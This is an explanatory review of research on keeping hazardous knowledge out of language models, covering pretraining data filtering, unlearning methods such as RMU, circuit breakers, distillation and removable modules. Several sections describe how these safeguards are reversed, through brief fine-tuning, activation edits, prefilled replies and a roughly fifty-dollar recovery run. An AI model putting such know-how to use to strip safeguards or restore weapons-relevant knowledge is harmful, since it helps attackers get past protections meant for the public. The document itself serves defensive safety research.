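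In one study's educational web text, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. The study's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in them were medical. Deleting these documents would therefore discard as much non-medical text as medical text, and would still leave medical fragments throughout the rest. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

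Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford automated it in four steps:

1. They took an existing language model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Other language models described the features and identified the medical ones, of which the researchers kept 600.
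2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
4. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier, which then labelled the full corpus cheaply.

The small classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security depending on what follows. On held-out web text, it had an F1 score of 0.894.

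The researchers then tried two ways of using the labels. The first, loss masking, changes what the model has to predict:

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 if the token is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still uses medical tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. The second method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact but lets the model learn something about medical words from how they affect the words around them. Removal prevents this but leaves many gaps in the text.

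Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters while deleting 3% to 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. After either kind of filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

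When the researchers asked how to distinguish a cold from Covid, a model trained with masking answered that Covid is associated with temperatures below freezing, apparently confusing the illness with cold weather. Such answers would be of little use to a malicious user, but a patient might not realise how bad they were.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared their own method with both kinds of filtering, again with medicine as the forget domain. They measured the loss on correct answers, which rises as a model assigns those answers lower probability. In models with about 1 billion parameters, document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 for medicine and 0.44 for biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering thus removed much more medicine, but the harm to biology grew in about the same proportion, which shows that a token filter can still do considerable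 damage to neighbouring science. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford, because a document filter strict enough to remove as much medicine might have harmed biology more.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The best-known result from the token experiment is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The measure compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicts medical text equally well:

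slowdown = *C* / *C*₀

Rathi and Radford estimate that an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth as much training computation as the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal to reach the same loss on medical text.

The slowdowns are easier to understand as differences in model size. Training text increased in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore makes a filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it about as good as an unfiltered model with only about 20 million. The smallest model in the main comparison had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure probably relies on extending the trend beyond the models that were trained.

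Slowdowns also look dramatic because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Suppose loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. A 30-fold slowdown would then mean a loss about 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss about 56% higher. The second slowdown is about 230 times as large as the first, but its effect on loss is only about three times as large. The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it would be to restore the knowledge, since someone restoring medical knowledge would start with a model that already understands language.

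The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They removed text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, making this one of the few filtering experiments to include a nuclear subject. They labelled text by its source, such as a repository of US Department of Energy research, so their labels were much more accurate than a web filter's would be. They measured how well the models predicted ordinary scientific text and did not test knowledge of weapons.

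In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the slowdown grew with model size. Part of this widening gap is expected, because a larger unfiltered model also trains on more medical text. For safety, the absolute level of knowledge matters more than the gap, and a big enough filtered model could still reach a dangerous level. Rathi and Radford warn that the gap might stop widening and start to narrow if very capable models can learn from the few examples the filter misses.

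Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences instead of language. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. The paper describes whether the findings from language models apply to these biological models as an open question.

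### Missed documents

A filter can miss hazardous text or delete harmless text. In tests, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist caught about 98% of proxy documents. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that they probably removed the vast majority of proxy material, but the test was easier than real filtering. Most of the test documents were research papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the same collection that supplied the blocklist's terms. The test also included web pages, but the researchers took these from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so it was almost certain to catch them. How much hazardous text the blocklist misses on the open web is therefore unknown.

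If 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents contained proxy knowledge, a 2% miss rate would leave about 82,000 of them in the data, more than three times the number of papers in the WMDP forget set. Most would probably be less informative than a research paper, but a model can learn a fact without seeing every copy of it.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. The first few added errors did the most harm, and further errors did progressively less. Improving an already good classifier may therefore help more than the small gain in accuracy suggests. Filtering also became about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training, which is discouraging for developers who hope to filter only the mid-training data.

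Even with perfect labels, a filtered model learns some of the removed knowledge from related text. Roland and colleagues showed this with children's stories sorted by topic. A model that had never seen a story about deadlines predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training, presumably because most of what it needed appeared in stories on other topics. Weapons science is more specialised than children's stories, but it also builds on chemistry, biology and physics that a useful model should know.

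### The cost of deleting more

A developer can lower a classifier's threshold to catch more of the hazardous documents that look harmless, but this also removes more harmless documents that look hazardous. In Rathi and Radford's experiments on filtering out medical text, even a poor classifier could become an effective filter this way. It removed nearly all the medical text but only part of everything else, and a large enough model could learn the other subjects from what was left. At any given model size, though, models trained with more aggressive filters did worse on all subjects.

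The *Deep Ignorance* filters erred heavily towards deleting too much. In tests, between 42% and 56% of the documents the blocklist flagged were harmless. More than a third of the test documents were proxy material, which is much rarer on the web, so the share of mistaken deletions there must be higher. Raising the classifier's threshold to 0.5 would have kept any document it rated as probably harmless and removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed.

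O'Brien and colleagues published examples of documents that even the weak filter removed, including a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting code. Removing these does a model little harm. But the filter also removed a study of patients with hepatitis B and a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, and legitimate users would want a model to know this kind of medical research.

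To make up for the text they filtered out, O'Brien and colleagues reused some of the remaining documents in *Deep Ignorance*, and Chen and colleagues drew extra ones from a larger pool in Anthropic's experiment. Neither study therefore fully measures how much losing text harms a model's performance. A developer that already trains on all the good text it can find has no such pool. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied training with abundant computation and scarce data, and found that with enough computation, not filtering worked best. The filters it tested were meant to remove low-quality text, so the result doesn't account for the safety benefit of deleting hazardous material. But it suggests that deleting text harms performance more as computing power grows faster than the supply of text.

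One response is to keep the hazardous text but label it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes inserting a marker before each hazardous sentence during further pretraining. This preserves the science but makes safety depend on the model's refusals. Another response is to confine the hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can switch off. When Roland and colleagues labelled only some of the hazardous text, this approach removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did, because a filter can delete only labelled text.

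## Unlearning and separable modules

Developers must filter data before pretraining, so removing another subject later means training the model again. Unlearning takes far less compute than retraining, and it needs only a sample of the hazardous text, not a label for every document. But it has to reverse learning that is spread across billions of parameters, and most of the evidence suggests that it hides the knowledge without erasing it. Some researchers have therefore tried a compromise, in which they pretrain the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in parameters the developer can later delete.

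### Pushing activations off course

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, divides them into those that change the model's parameters and those that intervene only while the model runs, for example by corrupting its input. The second kind preserves general ability but may leave the knowledge in place.

The simplest way to change the parameters is to run training partly in reverse. A method called gradient difference makes the model worse at predicting text from the forget domain and better at predicting text from the retain domain:

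loss = −*L*(forget text) + *L*(retain text)

Nothing limits how far the first term can fall, so this method can ruin the whole model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues released together with WMDP, works on activations instead. These are the internal values that a model computes as it reads. RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and minimises

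loss = ‖*a*(forget text) − *k***v**‖² + *λ*‖*a*(retain text) − *a*₀(retain text)‖²

Here *a* is the edited model's activation at one chosen layer, averaged over tokens in the loss, and *a*₀ is the frozen copy's activation at the same layer. The vector **v** is a fixed random direction, *k* sets the size of the target, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, which later layers process poorly. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough.

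Their forget text for biology was a set of research papers, and their retain text came from Wikipedia. They had also collected general biology papers to use as retain text, but found that RMU worked better when the two sets were very different, because similar text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, since they doubted that the reduction in risk would justify the damage to general ability. The results for three open-weight models were:

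| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that removed the most biology knowledge lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and also lowered the MMLU score to 51.2%.

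RMU changed the overall MMLU score only slightly, but it greatly lowered the scores for virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget domain, including on introductory material. It preserved the college biology score. Because the retain text was an encyclopedia, the training loss did not distinguish ordinary virology from hazardous virology.

The biology scores are also well below what ignorance alone would produce. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scores 39.9%. A model that scores 31% has probably lost the ability to process the question, which is different from not knowing the answer. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the edited Yi-34B responded to an attack with gibberish.

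### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended this approach from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. Their method, circuit breaking, has no random target. It makes the activations for harmful text orthogonal to the original ones, meaning at right angles to them:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*a*, *a*₀))

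The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum of the cosine and 0 stops training from pushing the activations past a right angle. This avoids the tuning RMU needs to find a good value for *k*. As in RMU, another term keeps activations for harmless text close to their original values. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both terms.

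The harmful examples contain replies without the requests that prompted them, because a model with refusal training would refuse the requests and never reach the activation states that the method is supposed to disrupt. Zou and colleagues also added refusals to the retain text for one model, so that circuit breaking would not damage its existing refusals.

In tests on a general set of harmful requests, made both directly and under nine kinds of attack, circuit breaking cut the average rate of harmful compliance from 76.7% to 9.8% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with little change in general ability. The reduction was especially large when the attacker supplied the opening of the reply, with the Llama model's rate falling from 84.9% to 3.3%. Unlike ordinary refusal training, which mostly affects the first few tokens of a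 reply, circuit breaking can interrupt an answer that has already begun.

In the simple model of expected harm, this is strong evidence that *c* is lower but very little evidence about *h*. The tests measured compliance, not knowledge of weapons science, and none of the nine attacks retrained the model.

### Hidden or erased

Li and colleagues suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. They argued that this was acceptable for a hosted model, since the developer can apply unlearning after any customer fine-tuning and just before deployment. Later in 2024, two studies tested how much knowledge remained.

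Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had truly erased the date, the edited model's parameters would show no predictable trace of which year was correct. Formally, the mutual information between the answer *Y* and the parameters after unlearning, *U*(*θ*), must be zero:

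*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

They couldn't calculate this for a real model, so they devised a test. They collected facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and divided them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five, they fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The four groups don't contain the answers to the fifth, so correct answers beyond guessing must come mainly from knowledge that was still in the model. They then calculated

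recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger applied RMU and two other methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at strengths that reduced its accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% for historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. That figure includes correct guesses, so if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that retraining restored about 79% of its margin above chance. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

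Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays to check how much the retraining procedure itself teaches a model. After retraining on some of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before scored no more than 31.2% on the rest, so the procedure taught it very little. When Deeb and Roger first taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. A method can therefore look effective on facts that a model learned recently and still fail on facts from pretraining, which is where weapons knowledge would come from.

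Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning directly with refusal training. They used Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before any safeguard. To look past refusals, they counted whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its answer. Fine-tuning on ten examples from outside the forget domain had these effects:

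| Safeguard | Biology score with safeguard | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO, another unlearning method | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO, used here as refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have survived. RMU lost more of its effect than refusal training did, although it had done the least damage to general ability. Łucki and colleagues also brought the RMU model back to 64.7% by altering its activations, without changing any parameters. Unlearning's one advantage was that simple attempts to read the answers from the model's intermediate layers worked less well than after refusal training.

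RMU's loss helps explain why the method is so easy to reverse. Training can minimize the loss on hazardous text by disrupting activations at one layer, without changing facts stored elsewhere in the model. Anything that cancels the disruption makes those facts available again.

Later work has refined this approach without overcoming the weakness. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds on RMU and tries to disturb only the relevant features, mainly to spare neighbouring knowledge. According to *K-Bench*, parameter-editing methods still rely on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what it knows.

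### Training a fresh model on the edited one's outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption under ideal conditions. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. An evaluation based on outputs would have found that unlearning had worked perfectly. But when the researchers taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

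They also trained a third model from random parameters to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. They got the same result when they retained addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division. Models that behave alike can differ greatly in how quickly they relearn a removed skill, and starting from random parameters eliminates most of that difference.

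This suggests a remedy based on distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the edited model into a new one. The new model learns only from what the edited model's outputs convey, so it does not acquire most of the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried this with RMU and two other methods. In every case the distilled model relearned the missing skill more slowly than the edited one, and sometimes about as slowly as a model that had never had the skill.

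Distillation also passes on the faults of the unlearning method. In the arithmetic test, RMU left a model with 62% accuracy on the retained skill and 6.8% on the removed one. The best method left 80% accuracy on the retained skill and 1.3% on the removed one. The model distilled from the RMU version was correspondingly less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and then repairing it by distillation:

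*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*)*θ*(edited) + *αβN*

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its scale, and *α* controls how much of the edited model is kept. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, and when both *α* and *β* are 1 the model starts again from random parameters. More damage makes the knowledge harder to relearn but takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation and needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

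Those results are for languages and arithmetic. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter model with *α* at only 0.25. The method slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining. A large developer could run a longer repair, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, but this experiment doesn't establish how much biology a model would keep after a longer repair.

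### Deciding where knowledge is stored

Removing knowledge after training is difficult partly because ordinary training lets every document change every parameter. For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each parameter to improve the model's predictions. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes multiplying parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 0 blocks learning in that part of the network, and a value of 1 allows it. If hazardous text can change only a designated region, the developer can delete that region after training.

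Researchers tested an unlearning method on a small model trained on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned a forest, woodland or tree as material to forget. They added extra neurons to the model, directed learning from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, deleted the neurons, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed the topic better than filtering the training data did.

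Gradient routing can beat filtering because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another experiment, they directed learning about a single token, "California", to one dimension of the model's activations. That dimension also became associated with tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not targeted. Once a region of the model specialises in a topic, related text seems to affect that region most, even if the text is unlabelled. Filtering offers no comparable protection when it misses a document.

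*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real hazardous subjects by removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Text that a classifier confidently labelled as biology updated only a designated set of parameters. The researchers switched those parameters off for text confidently labelled as something else, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Text the classifier was uncertain about updated all the parameters.

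At any given level of general performance, the method removed more biology than a filter that deleted biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance, and restoring the missing biology took seven times as much fine-tuning text as it did after RMU. In separate tests on models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled forget text leaked into the rest of the network in larger models.

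### A core with removable modules

The most developed version of this idea is gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, by Roland and colleagues. Language models contain blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activations for each token. GRAM keeps a large core MLP in each block and adds a small auxiliary one for each sensitive domain. The output of a block is

output = *E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*)

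*E*₁ is the core, which is always on. The others are auxiliary modules, and each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0. The label on the training data sets the switches, unlike in mixture-of-experts models, where a learned component chooses which parts to use. In the main experiment on scientific text, the rules were:

| Training batch | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, plus one random module 20% of the time | All active parts |
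| Text from a sensitive domain | Core and that domain's module | The module always, the core half of the time |

The core includes everything the modules share, such as the layers that relate tokens to one another. Activating a random module on some general text keeps active modules from disrupting the core. The developer can remove a domain after training by setting its module's switch to 0 or deleting the module.

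The core learns from sensitive text half of the time. Roland and colleagues varied this proportion on children's stories and found that raising it improved the model at the topics it was meant to keep, but also at those it was meant to lose. Deleting a module therefore removes what the module learned but leaves some knowledge of the subject in the core.

They measured the results with a compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline of the same size trained on all the data:

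compute ratio = *s*(model's loss) / *s*(baseline's final loss)

Here *s*(loss) is the number of training steps the baseline needs to reach a given loss. The researchers fitted the curve loss = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^−*γ* to the baseline's loss during training and solved for *s*. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for all knowledge a user should have access to and 0 for everything else.

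On the children's stories, with four topics as sensitive domains, the average ratios were:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering throughout. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it is meant to forget, lost nearly all its effect after brief fine-tuning.

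### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general text included scientific papers from other fields in the same format, so that a poor virology score would reflect a lack of virology knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with research papers.

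On general text, retained domains and removed domains, GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce a general model and one model for each domain, whereas GRAM produced all five versions in one run with the same computation as the baseline. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. In example sentences that the researchers chose, removing a module made technical terms harder to predict but barely affected ordinary words.

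A simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a model on general text alone, then adds a small set of extra parameters, called a low-rank adapter, for each domain. GRAM did better when the researchers turned on several domains at once. Its virology score held steady with all four modules active, while the adapters interfered with one another. GRAM's four modules work in any combination, which gives 16 versions of the model.

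GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM used it to train the core and every module. The compute ratio for removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods, though GRAM did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers had to make the modules much smaller to get this result, and they present absorption as only a likely explanation. The test may also overstate GRAM's performance, because hiding half of the labels doesn't reproduce the errors of a real classifier. A real classifier tends to miss the documents that look least like the rest of their domain, and those may be the hardest for a module to absorb.

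GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, so its gap with the baseline on removed domains also widened with size. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the domain it was meant to keep, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

Roland and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed domain could restore the model's ability in it. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than MaxEnt. Resistance increased with model size, but part of this trend may come from a relatively weaker attack, because the amount of fine-tuning text stayed the same while the pretraining data grew. Half a million tokens is about 22% of the text that the smallest baseline saw from each domain, but 0.2% for the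 largest. They say the test models a limited adversary, and they expect more data or computation to restore some of the ability, even after filtering.

### Different knowledge for different users

Filtering and unlearning normally produce one model with one set of abilities. Li and colleagues suggested giving approved users, such as virologists, the original model and everyone else the unlearned one, but that means running two models. With GRAM, a developer could train one model and turn on the virology module only for people whose identity and purpose it had checked. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would be using it without that module. The developer could also delete the module before releasing the parameters publicly.

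Unlike filtering or refusal training, restricting access this way reduces *h* for most users while keeping the knowledge available to some. However, the safeguard also depends on the identity checks, since anyone who passes them gets the full capability.

So far the evidence comes only from pretraining, and Roland and colleagues tested only text prediction. They don't know whether instruction tuning or refusal training would strengthen or weaken the separation, and they acknowledge that a production version would take considerable engineering.

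The labels also determine which knowledge users lose when a module is switched off. The virology module in these experiments was trained on virology papers in general, so switching it off removes ordinary virology along with anything dangerous. A narrower module would preserve more of what students and doctors need, but building one would require a classifier that can separate hazardous virology from the rest, which is the same problem that makes filtering imprecise.

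## How removed knowledge comes back

Someone who wants removed knowledge back can train the model on it, supply it in the prompt or through a search tool, or ask the model to work it out from the general science it still has. The effort required is easiest to measure for training. Supplying a passage takes almost no effort once someone has found it, and nobody has yet measured how much effort it takes to get the model to work the knowledge out.

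### Training on the missing material

*Deep Ignorance* contains the largest public test of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, going through them twice. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. They did four runs per model, two that changed all the parameters and two that trained only a small set of added ones. The proxy scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, according to a summary in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of informal posts by the project's lead researcher.

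The models' resistance is more impressive because the forget set they were trained on includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions. However, models with 6.9 billion parameters and fairly little pretraining learn slowly by current standards, and a stronger model might learn more from the same papers. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a different attack might have worked better.

Earlier tests were much smaller. *Deep Ignorance* compares its attack with ten earlier ones that tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. Four of the ten stopped after 20 steps or fewer, and the longest ran for 3,000. Step counts alone can mislead, because one step may process a single example or more than a hundred. Multiplying steps by examples per step gives 160,000 for the new attack, which is about two and a half times the largest earlier total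 of 64,000 and many times the total for most of the others.

The researchers also repeated the training with ordinary Wikipedia text in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' proxy scores didn't change. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that filtering works differently from the methods developers apply after pretraining. Unrelated Wikipedia articles can't teach a model specialised virology, so training on them can only uncover knowledge the model still has.

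Filtering worked less well when O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal activations directly. The filtered models' scores rose on multiple-choice questions, though not when the models had to rate each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out a general skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack.

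### Where refusal training falls on this scale

Refusal training is among the easiest safeguards to undo. In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the lost proxy score after refusal training, and nearly all of it after unlearning with RMU. The attack on the filtered models used about 80,000 on-topic examples and still did not fully restore the knowledge.

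In the 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues review earlier work and conclude that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid existing safeguards for open-weight models. In their announcement of the results, they write that safeguards borrowed from hosted models are trivial to bypass by fine-tuning, and that people can do it by accident.

Once a model stops refusing, all its knowledge is available to the attacker, including facts the attacker didn't know to look for. A model built on filtered data, by contrast, mainly gains what is in the new data the attacker trains it on. Two safeguards that take equal effort to undo could therefore leave an attacker with very different amounts of help.

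### How many tokens it takes

Researchers can compare removal methods by counting the fine-tuning tokens a model needs before it matches an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford did this for methods meant to remove medical knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, using whichever settings got there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the model treated with RMU, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many.

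A safeguard's score before an attack is a poor guide to how long it will last. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model appeared to have the least medical knowledge, with a loss on medical text about three times that of the token-removal model. Its loss fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

The advantage of document filtering over unlearning is surprisingly small here. In *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, filtering outlasted the post-training safeguards by more than an order of magnitude. Part of the explanation is probably that the two studies measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but to answer a question about a particular virus it needs the fact itself. The studies also used filters of different strictness and compared filtering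 with different post-training methods.

Glarou and Jaggi used the same finish line to test a more active approach. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, then used the most strongly medical ones as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting those documents. They call this suppression. These are the medical tokens each model needed to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart:

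| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, recovery took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after filtering alone. Suppression also raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Yet every safeguard in the table failed within the attack budget, and the attacks needed little text. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and even the 2.09 million tokens needed after suppression were only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

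A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows again that a model's initial ignorance can be misleading. Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When a 113-million-parameter model used the same averages for both, suppression raised its loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model took no longer to recover than it did with separate averages. Sharing the averages also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

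These studies don't settle whether recovery gets harder as models grow. In the table, the number of tokens needed to recover knowledge falls slightly with model size after document filtering but rises fivefold after suppression. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining budget to recover, and that this share shrank faster after unlearning than after filtering. Experiments on protein models found the opposite trend. GRAM, the design with removable modules, resisted recovery about as well as filtering at every size, though this result covers only recovery attempts using half a million tokens.

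### What fifty dollars buys

Token counts can be turned into money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* does this for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, a kind of data-centre chip. The protein paper takes that as the total for all four runs, which makes 34 GPU-hours. A run that changes every parameter takes longer than one that trains a few added ones, so the paper allows about 10 GPU-hours for it:

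10 GPU-hours × $5 per GPU-hour = $50

Scaling down from the compute used for pretraining gives a similar estimate. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 GPU-hours to train a model on 550 billion tokens. At the same speed, training on 305 million tokens would take just under 9 GPU-hours. The full pretraining would have cost roughly $62,000 at $4 per GPU-hour, the protein paper's price for the slightly older chips that O'Brien and colleagues used. An attacker who starts from the released model pays less than a thousandth of that.

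The protein paper concludes that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. The experiment doesn't establish this, because spending $50 brought the filtered models only part of the way back to the unfiltered model's score. The cost of full recovery is unknown, though it may not be much higher. In the protein models themselves, the researchers did reach full recovery, and the most expensive case cost about $80.

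Even a large error in the estimate wouldn't put the attack out of reach. The computation needed for training is roughly

computation = 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. If full recovery took a hundred times as many tokens, the bill would be about $5,000. It would be about the same for a model a hundred times larger trained on the original 305 million tokens, although that would also require many more GPUs working together. These are small sums for a company or a criminal group, and within reach of many individuals.

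Suitable data and skill may therefore be larger barriers than computing, and the protein paper notes that an attacker might lack either. In *Deep Ignorance*, specialists had already picked out the relevant papers, which contain proxy knowledge. Someone after real weapons knowledge would have to find text that contained it and separate the sound material from the worthless. That is hard for the novices developers worry about most, and anyone who could do it would already have much of the knowledge the filter removed.

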